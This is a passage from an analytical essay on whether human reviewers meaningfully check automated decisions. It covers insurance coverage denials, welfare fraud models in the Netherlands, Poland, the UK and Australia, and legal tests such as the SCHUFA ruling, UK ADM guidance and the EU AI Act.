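For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, and recovery from a broken leg can't be predicted that precisely. The target might instead have applied to an average across patients, in which case 100 patients with 20-day forecasts would have 20 spare days between them. One patient who needed three extra weeks would use up all of them, and someone else would have to leave early to meet the target.

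A target like this would matter even though coordinators cannot refuse coverage. Approving extra days moves a coordinator's patients further above the forecast, while referring the case to a medical director does not, so she has a reason to refer patients she would otherwise have approved. The doctors would then see more cases and could refuse more of them, however carefully they read the files. The forecast also influences when a check takes place, and a check on day 15 instead of day 20 could let the doctor end coverage five days sooner. UnitedHealth's statement that only doctors refuse coverage could therefore be true while the forecast still affects how many people they refuse.

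The target could also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a patient goes home on day 20 because the plan has stopped paying, a forecast of 20 days will look exactly right in the records.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he was having physical therapy in early July. It also admits that his plan did not cover the services he received after it refused further coverage. The two sides dispute whether nH Predict replaced a doctor's judgement.

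In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, since its plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The Cigna plaintiffs also rely heavily on such a written promise, and an insurer that never promised a human decision would have been harder to sue.

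### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the request in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth to handle this kind of care, whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code or the data behind the forecasts.

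The order requires UnitedHealth to provide documents going back to November 2017 on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. This is the most useful part of the order for checking STAT's report, because the documents could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

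Elkins also cites a Senate investigation to explain why the documents are relevant. She says it confirmed that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She does not find that the software caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong, and she defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

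After UnitedHealth told the court that some records went back nearly nine years, the judge gave it until 29 April to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for their attempt to represent all affected patients. In its answer of 4 September, UnitedHealth still denies wrongdoing.

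### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of refusals

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows its model "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) reports. They base this figure on their claim that about 90% of the refusals patients appeal are reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

Even if the 90% is accurate, it covers only the refusals that somebody appealed, which may be very few. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, though that figure is not specific to UnitedHealth or nH Predict. At these rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, and 18 of those would succeed. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, so the true share of wrongful refusals could be anything from 0.18% to almost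 100%.

The answer depends on who appeals. Let *w* be the share of all refusals that are wrong, and let *k* be how many times more likely a wrongly refused patient is to appeal than a rightly refused one. If appeals always reach the correct result, the share that succeed is

*kw* / (*kw* + 1 − *w*).

If wrongly and rightly refused patients are equally likely to appeal, *k* is 1 and a 90% reversal rate means that 90% of refusals are wrong. If wrongly refused patients are nine times as likely to appeal, the same reversal rate means that 50% are wrong. If they are 81 times as likely, only 10% of refusals are wrong.

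People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which suggests that *k* is above 1 and that the 90% overstates the problem. But the patients who most need care may be the least able to fill in forms. If they appeal half as often as everyone else, about 95% of refusals are wrong.

A refusal may be reversed because the patient sent new evidence, even if the first reviewer made no mistake. An error rate for refusals also does not measure how accurately nH Predict forecasts lengths of stay. A tool could forecast the average stay very well and still contribute to many wrongful refusals if staff treated the average as a limit for everyone.

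A high reversal rate is a good reason to investigate. Finding the actual error rate would require a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. Independent clinicians could then judge each case without knowing what the insurer had decided.

### Requiring a clinician to make each refusal

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is meant to ensure that a clinician actually decides whether care is medically necessary. State law already specified who could refuse care as medically unnecessary, and SB 1120 adds what that person must consider, including the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and its output may not be based solely on data about groups of patients. The law applies to artificial intelligence, algorithms and other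 software tools, so an insurer probably couldn't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does, that its software is neither AI nor an algorithm.

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could not meet this standard. It is less clear whether SB 1120 would prevent the pressure that STAT described. A coordinator with a target could still refer a patient to a doctor who reads everything the law requires. The law sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Its reach is also limited, because many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and fall outside state insurance law, and federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage.

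Regulators could check compliance with a minimum review time using records that insurers already keep. ProPublica reports that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Such records can show that a doctor handled too many cases to have read the files, but they are less useful for showing that she did read them, because someone can leave a file open for five minutes without looking at it. A minimum time would also waste effort on easy cases.

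When an insurer has to spend $200 on individual review to refuse a $200 claim, as with the nerve test, it will often just pay. This lets through more wrongful awards, and Muney is right that somebody has to pay for them. But it also protects patients from wrongful refusals that are too small to be worth appealing.

The federal government is testing a clinician requirement in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval before treatment. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and a type of keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing one. If a request is refused, the treating doctor can resubmit it with more evidence.

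The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the clinician who must approve each refusal works for a company that profits from it. If the company's share is 10%, refusing a treatment that costs $10,000 earns it $1,000, while approving the treatment earns it nothing. If the company loses the $1,000 when a doctor successfully challenges a wrongful refusal, but only half of wrongful refusals are successfully challenged, each one still earns it $500 on average. If auditors checked a random 5% of refusals, the penalty for each wrongful one they found would have to be about $10,000 to cancel out that gain. Nobody can tell from WISeR's savings alone whether its quality adjustments are strong enough, because a wrongful refusal saves as much money as a justified one.

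A flat fee per case would remove the reward for refusing claims. But the company would earn more per hour if its clinicians worked faster, which could again lead to reviews that take seconds. Random audits would still be necessary, and they would have to include approvals, because a hurried clinician could just as easily approve everything.

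## Welfare caseworkers who could overrule the computer

A welfare caseworker usually earns the same salary whether she approves or refuses a claim, so she lacks the WISeR contractors' financial reason to refuse. In the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom, caseworkers reviewed software's conclusions about people seeking help, and each government let the caseworkers make the final decision. The three systems differed in how much caseworkers knew about the software's conclusions and how hard it was to disagree with them.

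### Dutch parents flagged without a reason

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare. Parents receive the money in advance, based on their own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and a parent who estimates badly has to repay some of it later. When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the scheme, it reported about 583,000 recipient households. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, had good reason to look for mistakes early because a large repayment could ruin a family.

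From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official had to review the highest-scoring applications by hand and could decide that nothing was wrong. But Amnesty found that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

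Suppose the model flags a mother because her childcare hours doubled in one month. An official who knows this can ask for the nursery's invoice, see that the hours are real and clear the file in minutes. If the official doesn't know the reason, she has to check the income, the address, the contract and every payment. She also starts with a suspicion she can't test, because she knows only that the model predicted a mistake, and she may assume a missing receipt is that mistake.

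Reviewers who aren't shown the reason for a recommendation also can't notice when it is a bad one. McDonald could see that ChatGPT had misdescribed the flap books because its explanation was available to read. The Dutch officials had no explanation to object to, although the model did use a bad reason. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Another was how long ago the applicant had received a citizen service number. The state gives this number to babies when their parents register them and to newcomers when they settle, so an adult with a recent number has probably moved from abroad.

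According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the tax authority also still had dual-nationality records for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, four years after it should have deleted them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, including the citizenship indicator.

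### How Dutch law multiplied the harm

The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), its answers to common questions about its report.

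Much of the damage came from how the tax authority interpreted the law. It often demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent could not prove she had paid her own share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €300 of her own payments might owe all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. The tax authority also refused its normal repayment plans to parents it considered grossly negligent or dishonest.

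Parents could also come under suspicion without a high score. A separate fraud team investigated childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In the best-known case, from 2014, it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same agency. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 described the treatment of parents as an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

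The model influenced which parents an official examined, but the law set how much they had to repay for a mistake. If the tax authority had chosen files at random, fewer immigrant families would have come under review, but the parent with €300 of missing receipts would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the model and asked only for the unproven €300, biased selection would still have been unfair but would seldom have ruined anyone. A well-informed official could have cleared more innocent parents but could not have forgiven a debt that the courts told her to collect.

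### Polish clerks who kept the computer's answer

From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers on a computer. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, explains that the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. For example, the clerk had to choose one of 22 answers for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights, the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile from the total.

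The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Profile I, for people who needed little help, covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II covered 65% and profile III covered 33%. People in profile III had the least access to ordinary job programmes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in profile III. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that profiling shut many people out of these programmes and took away their right to appeal.

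More accurate scoring would not necessarily have helped them. A single mother in a village with no bus may well find it harder than most people to get a job, so a high score for difficulty could be correct. Officials chose to offer less help to people with high scores, perhaps because they expected a training course to do more for someone closer to finding work. A clerk could correct a wrong answer about the bus, but she could not change what help people in profile III were offered.

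Labour office clerks could change a person's profile, but published figures show that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reported reasons were a lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile.

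Of the three reasons, only the belief in objectivity fits the usual picture of automation bias. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change it. Many offices evidently had a low opinion of the tool, yet their clerks left its results unchanged. Those answers came from offices, not individual clerks, and a clerk may find a tool useless without thinking that a particular profile is wrong. Even so, a clerk who doubts the computer has a reason to follow it if disagreeing takes time she doesn't have and may annoy her boss.

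In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the boss accepts a proposal because she knows less than the agent. The Polish clerk had just met the applicant and probably knew things that none of the 22 answers covered. She had the information to disagree, but the applicant would get most of the benefit if she did, and she would bear the burden.

The override rate may understate how often clerks disagreed with the software, because a clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked different answers before the software calculated it. This would help only people whose clerk understood the scoring, and HIIG reports that the system confused both clerks and the unemployed.

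Profiling ended after a legal challenge that had little to do with the clerks. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly objecting that parliament should have set out in law which personal data the tool could use. The tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year without ever having to show that clerks had real control over the profiles.

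### British staff who don't know the computer flagged the claim

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes. A new claimant normally waits about five weeks for the first payment, but she can ask for a repayable advance if she can't manage until then. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require an in-person appointment before paying one. After the DWP moved applications online, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months.

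Since 2021, a machine learning model has estimated the probability that each request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' own fairness analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an employee reviews the available information on each request the model flags as high risk, then approves or declines the advance. The department calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard".

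The employee doesn't see the risk rating or know that the model sent the request. DWP also mixes in some low-risk requests. Like the Dutch official, she doesn't know why the model chose the file, but she has less reason to assume that something is wrong with it. This protects against automation bias, as long as there are enough low-risk requests. If 95 of every 100 files came from the model's high-risk group, an experienced employee would soon expect trouble in all of them. DWP has not published the proportion of low-risk requests.

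Hiding the flag also has a drawback, because employees who don't know what the model reacted to can't report that it reacts to the wrong things. DWP has to find such faults in its statistics instead. The fairness analysis covers April 2024 to March 2025 and compares how often the model flagged different groups with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

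| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff refuse a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault. If the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44 and staff refuse 15, it has stopped the other 85 people without good reason. At the published ratios, it would flag 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65 and staff would refuse about 24, leaving about 256 people stopped without good reason. Careful staff can pay all of them, but only after a check that most people avoid. DWP concedes that the model is working less well than expected for some ages and says it will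 retrain it.

The nationality figures are harder to interpret. DWP treats them as a problem because the model flagged non-UK nationals much more often, but staff did not refuse a larger share of their flagged applications. But this also means a flag was about as reliable for one group as for the other, as one might hope from a fair model. Either way, a genuine applicant who was a non-UK national was more than twice as likely to face a check.

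### Staff decisions as safeguard and yardstick

DWP says the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample. If staff find fraud in 5% of ordinary requests, they would find it in 14.5% of flagged ones and pay the other 85.5%. The 5% is an illustration, because DWP publishes ratios and not the underlying rates. DWP puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25, or 7.5%, so 5% is not an especially low guess.

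If these figures are roughly right, 855 of every 1,000 people flagged had genuine requests, and automatic refusal would turn them all away. That error rate is far above the level at which human review starts to help in the earlier examples, so even a mediocre reviewer would prevent many wrongful refusals.

The number of wrongful refusals that remain is less clear. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts a flag as correct if the employee then refuses payment. If she wrongly refused 5% of those 855 people, the statistics would count all 43 as frauds that the model had correctly found. If staff were more suspicious of foreign applicants, their extra refusals would also make the model's flags for foreigners look more accurate. According to a DWP transparency record from December 2025, the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, so some of the 43 refusals could lead the next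 version to flag similar people.

The department's reassurance about delays is also incomplete. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay, but this figure excludes everyone whom staff refused, and up to half of the people it covers could have had much longer delays. Refused claimants can appeal or ask for another advance, and a refusal doesn't automatically end their main claim. These protections are useful, but they may be too slow for someone who needs grocery money this week.

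Critics also question whether the model is worth its costs. Schofield, the department's most senior official at the time, wrote to Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. He argued that the department's wider controls had prevented far more fraud. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says the model scores about a million people a year. If so, the model led staff to reject roughly one request for every 430 people it scored.

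Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but outsiders learned of it only after the charity Public Law Project made a freedom of information request. The 2025 analysis could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty's complaint that DWP may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. A DWP spokesperson told Trendall that "real people always make the final call". That addresses the worry that a computer might refuse someone by itself, but it doesn't show that the people decide fairly.

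The model was still in use in 2026. In August, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, said it was satisfied with the safeguards and closed its enquiry without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that officials had shown the authority, partly through classified information, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This finding is compatible with the higher flag rate for non-UK nationals, because other details of a claim can be linked to nationality, as the age of a citizen service number was in the Netherlands. Outsiders can't check whether the model uses such details, because DWP keeps its inputs secret, arguing that fraudsters could exploit them.

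DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September. The department is also testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department again promises that staff will make every decision. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of these reviews find a payment error, so most people who have to send in documents have done nothing wrong.

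### Robodebt, with the checks taken out

Australia went further and removed most of the individual checks. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. When the two differed, staff normally investigated, for example by asking an employer for payslips, before claiming any money back. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a computer did most of this work. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, and the person had to explain any difference from the income they had reported. If they couldn't, the computer usually calculated a debt from the average.

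Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and flag A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she had actually earned nothing. A caseworker with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

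The agency went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It pursued hundreds of thousands of people, many for money they did not owe. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Staff had previously limited the damage partly because they were slow, since even a caseworker who always trusted the average could not have sent out 20,000 false debts a week.

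### How much difference the caseworker made

Caseworkers alone do not explain the difference between Robodebt and the British model. Officials also reviewed the flagged files in the Dutch scandal, and the harm in all of these cases depended heavily on the rules. The average British advance is about £570, while a Dutch family could owe tens of thousands of euros, so a mistaken British refusal would do less damage even if the reviewers in both countries were equally careless.

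Robodebt doesn't isolate the effect of a caseworker either, because the government removed the staff checks and made averaging routine at about the same time. If it had kept the staff but ordered them to accept the average, they would have produced the same false debts more slowly. The student needed someone who could look at her payslips and was free to act on them.

The cases are better evidence about what stops a caseworker from helping. The Dutch officials lacked the model's reasons, and the law left them little room to be lenient. The Polish clerks could see the person in front of them but had little time and feared their supervisors. Telling reviewers why the software flagged a file would therefore have helped the Dutch officials more than the Polish clerks. Such explanations would also help reviewers interpret the software's output, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

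These cases don't show whether the British staff would make better decisions knowing why a request was flagged or not knowing. DWP could test this, because it already sends its staff a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests. It could tell only a random half of the staff what triggered each flag, then have independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from each half to see which group made fewer mistakes.

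## Legal tests for a human decision

An applicant's rights can also depend on whether a caseworker or loan officer really made the decision. European and British data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. An organisation that can show a person made the decision usually avoids the duties that come with this protection, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do for the decision to count as human.

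### When a credit score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender unfavourable information about a woman known in court papers as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA calculates how likely applicants are to repay by comparing them with people who share some of their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

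Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. When a lender refuses a loan, Article 22 does not apply if the refusal is the only decision and an employee made it.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. As for the effect on the applicant, the German court handling the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

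To avoid a gap in the law, the Court treated the score itself as a decision, which means SCHUFA has to explain how it reached the score. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had this duty, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates it.

The ruling also restricts scoring itself. The Court reads Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. An agency whose scores fall under it needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided such an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies create them.

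The weak point is that a credit agency's legal position now depends on its customers. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that a score's effect comes mainly from how much weight lenders give it. The same score could be an automated decision for a bank that always follows it but only information for a bank that doesn't. The Court set no threshold for that weight, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous evidence, because loan officers who refuse 97% of low scorers may be following the score or may have read the files and found the same problems.

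Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, much as Poland's did. The employment service's advisers made the final decisions, but the court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. It sent the case back to a lower court to find out whether it did.

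The EU's top court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of which data the agency had used and how, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

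### Uber's symbolic reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of Uber's own employees in reviewing automated fraud flags. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud, which cost them their income from the app. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases before it acted. The court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The employees worked from a distant office, and the drivers had no chance to give their side first.

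The judges expected Uber to show that its staff had made a real difference to the decisions, but it could not. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence, rather than on the driver, who cannot know what happened in an office in another country. It also gives companies a reason to record what their reviewers did, although they could fill those records with standard phrases.

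*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions covered by Article 22.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They apply from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

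Failing this test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British lender may let software decide most loan applications alone if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, a reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the result, and she must review it while it can still be changed. She must be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and she must consider the data and factors behind the result. McDonald at the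 NEH lacked the authority, and the Dutch officials had no way to understand why the model had flagged a family.

The review must come first, so a right of appeal does not count. In the ICO's example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it, so the decisions are solely automated. Helping to design the software does not count either, because the designers finished their work before the customer applied.

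In 2019 the ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the software, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records. The list of criteria in the 2026 draft omits this. It would be worth restoring, because some of the Polish clerks were afraid to change a profile even though they had the authority to do so.

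The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every person. The ICO says spot checks are not enough, because the people whose cases nobody checks have had a fully automated decision. This is fair to each applicant, but it does not always produce the fewest mistakes. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read only the 200 riskiest of 1,000 cases left fewer errors than one who read them all. Reading every case would pass the British test for everyone. A lender can still choose to review only the riskiest 200, but the other 800 decisions would fail the test, so it would have to give those people the safeguards for automated decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise.

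A more worrying limit concerns what counts as a decision. The ICO says that software does not make a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That makes sense for payment cards, but a government could argue that Robodebt also applied a simple rule, since officials had chosen the averaging method in advance. The ICO would have good grounds to disagree, because calculating a debt involves analysing someone's personal information and has legal effects. Crude formulas can do as much damage as sophisticated models, so the final guidance could usefully clarify whether software that applies one is making a decision.

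### How recruiters treat low scorers

Hiring provides the best evidence that the "every person" requirement matters. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about software that scores job applicants, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most employers believed the software only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced.

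The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers facing many applications often concentrated on the people with high scores and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of those at the bottom. In one case study, the software marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but she read the green candidates' answers, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked the button each time.

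So one manager using one system can make human decisions about some applicants and automated ones about others. The people who get the automated decisions are those who lose by them. It is the same pattern as in the arts fund, where the officer read the shortlist and the software disposed of the other 370. (The choir itself could not complain under these laws, which protect individuals and not organisations, but a solo singer in its place could.)

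The study is limited as evidence because the ICO describes what it "frequently saw" without giving numbers, and did not check whether the red candidates were unsuitable. Hiring managers may also behave differently from loan officers, who have to consider what a bad loan would cost. But the neglect came from having too many files and a convenient score, and both are present almost anywhere that software ranks people.

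The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Of the businesses that used AI, 84% said they checked its output and 67% said they checked it significantly. The employers in the hiring study would probably have given similar answers. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support".

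None of this guidance appears to be final. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had promised the final version for that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's older guidance remains available until the new version is finished. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

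### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The GDPR deals with how an organisation treated a particular person, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with how a developer builds the software. The article covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and those lenders use to assess creditworthiness.

The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

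Awareness of automation bias is the least convincing item on this list, because a warning may only make a loan officer more suspicious of all scores, accurate or not. Requiring that people be able to interpret the output is more useful, because it gives the officer something to check.

Article 14 does not require a human to read every file. A bank could conceivably comply by having trained staff watch for strange patterns in its lending and intervene when they find one, even if no person reviewed most applications. The Act also does not limit how many cases one overseer may handle.

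These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. For benefits and credit systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to these systems.

### An order not to defer

The United States has a rule against rubber-stamping that is not about software. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order on federal grantmaking that puts senior appointees in charge of reviewing new discretionary grants. The appointees may not "ministerially ratify or routinely defer to" other people's recommendations, and must use their own independent judgement. Agencies may still ask scientists and other experts to review applications, but only as advisers.

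The order justifies this with examples of grants that the president considered wasteful or ideological, such as funding for drag shows in Ecuador. It also argues that applicants who can afford specialist help have an advantage with reviewers. Both complaints rest on the idea that someone who answers to the president should decide how agencies spend public money, because taxpayers can vote out a president but not a peer review panel. This is a serious argument, and it applies equally well to an official who approves whatever an AI ranks highest.

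Scientists and university groups objected that the order lets political appointees overrule people who understand the work. Suppose a panel recommends 100 research projects, of which 15 are weak. An appointee without scientific training spots 30% of the weak ones and mistakes 10% of the sound ones for weak. On average, she cancels 4.5 weak projects and 8.5 sound ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 15 to 19. She would fully satisfy the order, while an appointee who accepted all 100 because the panel knew more than she did might violate it despite making fewer mistakes.

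The order also uses "independent" narrowly. The appointee must be independent of the experts but not of the White House, because grants must advance the president's policy priorities. The ban on deference doesn't require her to read the applications. The British test requires a reviewer to understand the recommendation and be able to reject it, while the American test concerns whether she follows it too readily. That is a different failing, and following a recommendation readily is sometimes not a failing.

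### One refusal under five tests

Suppose Lena, a self-employed stonemason, asks a bank for a €9,000 loan to buy a van. A credit agency's software gives her a credit score of 38 out of 100, largely because she has moved house four times in two years. She moved for jobs restoring churches and has never missed a payment.

The bank sends every application with a score below 50 to an experienced loan officer, who may approve anyone he likes. He spends 15 minutes on Lena's bank statements, phones her and is inclined to approve her. But the agency doesn't reveal what lowered her score, and he refuses because he worries that the agency knows something he doesn't. His colleagues usually do the same, and the bank turns down 97% of applicants who score below 50.

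If all five tests applied to this refusal, the likely results would be as follows.

| Test | What matters most | Likely result for Lena |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly the lender relies on the score | The score is an automated decision, since almost all low scorers get a refusal |
| Uber | Whether the reviewer's part was more than symbolic | A human decision, since the officer studied her finances and spoke to her |
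| British draft guidance | Authority, understanding, timing and power to change the result | Unclear, since he had the power but could not weigh the factors behind the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the software lets trained people interpret and reject its output | Probably a breach by the agency, since the officer could reject the score but not interpret it |
| US grantmaking order | Whether the decision-maker used his own judgement | A failure, since he put his own view aside and the bank's staff do so routinely |

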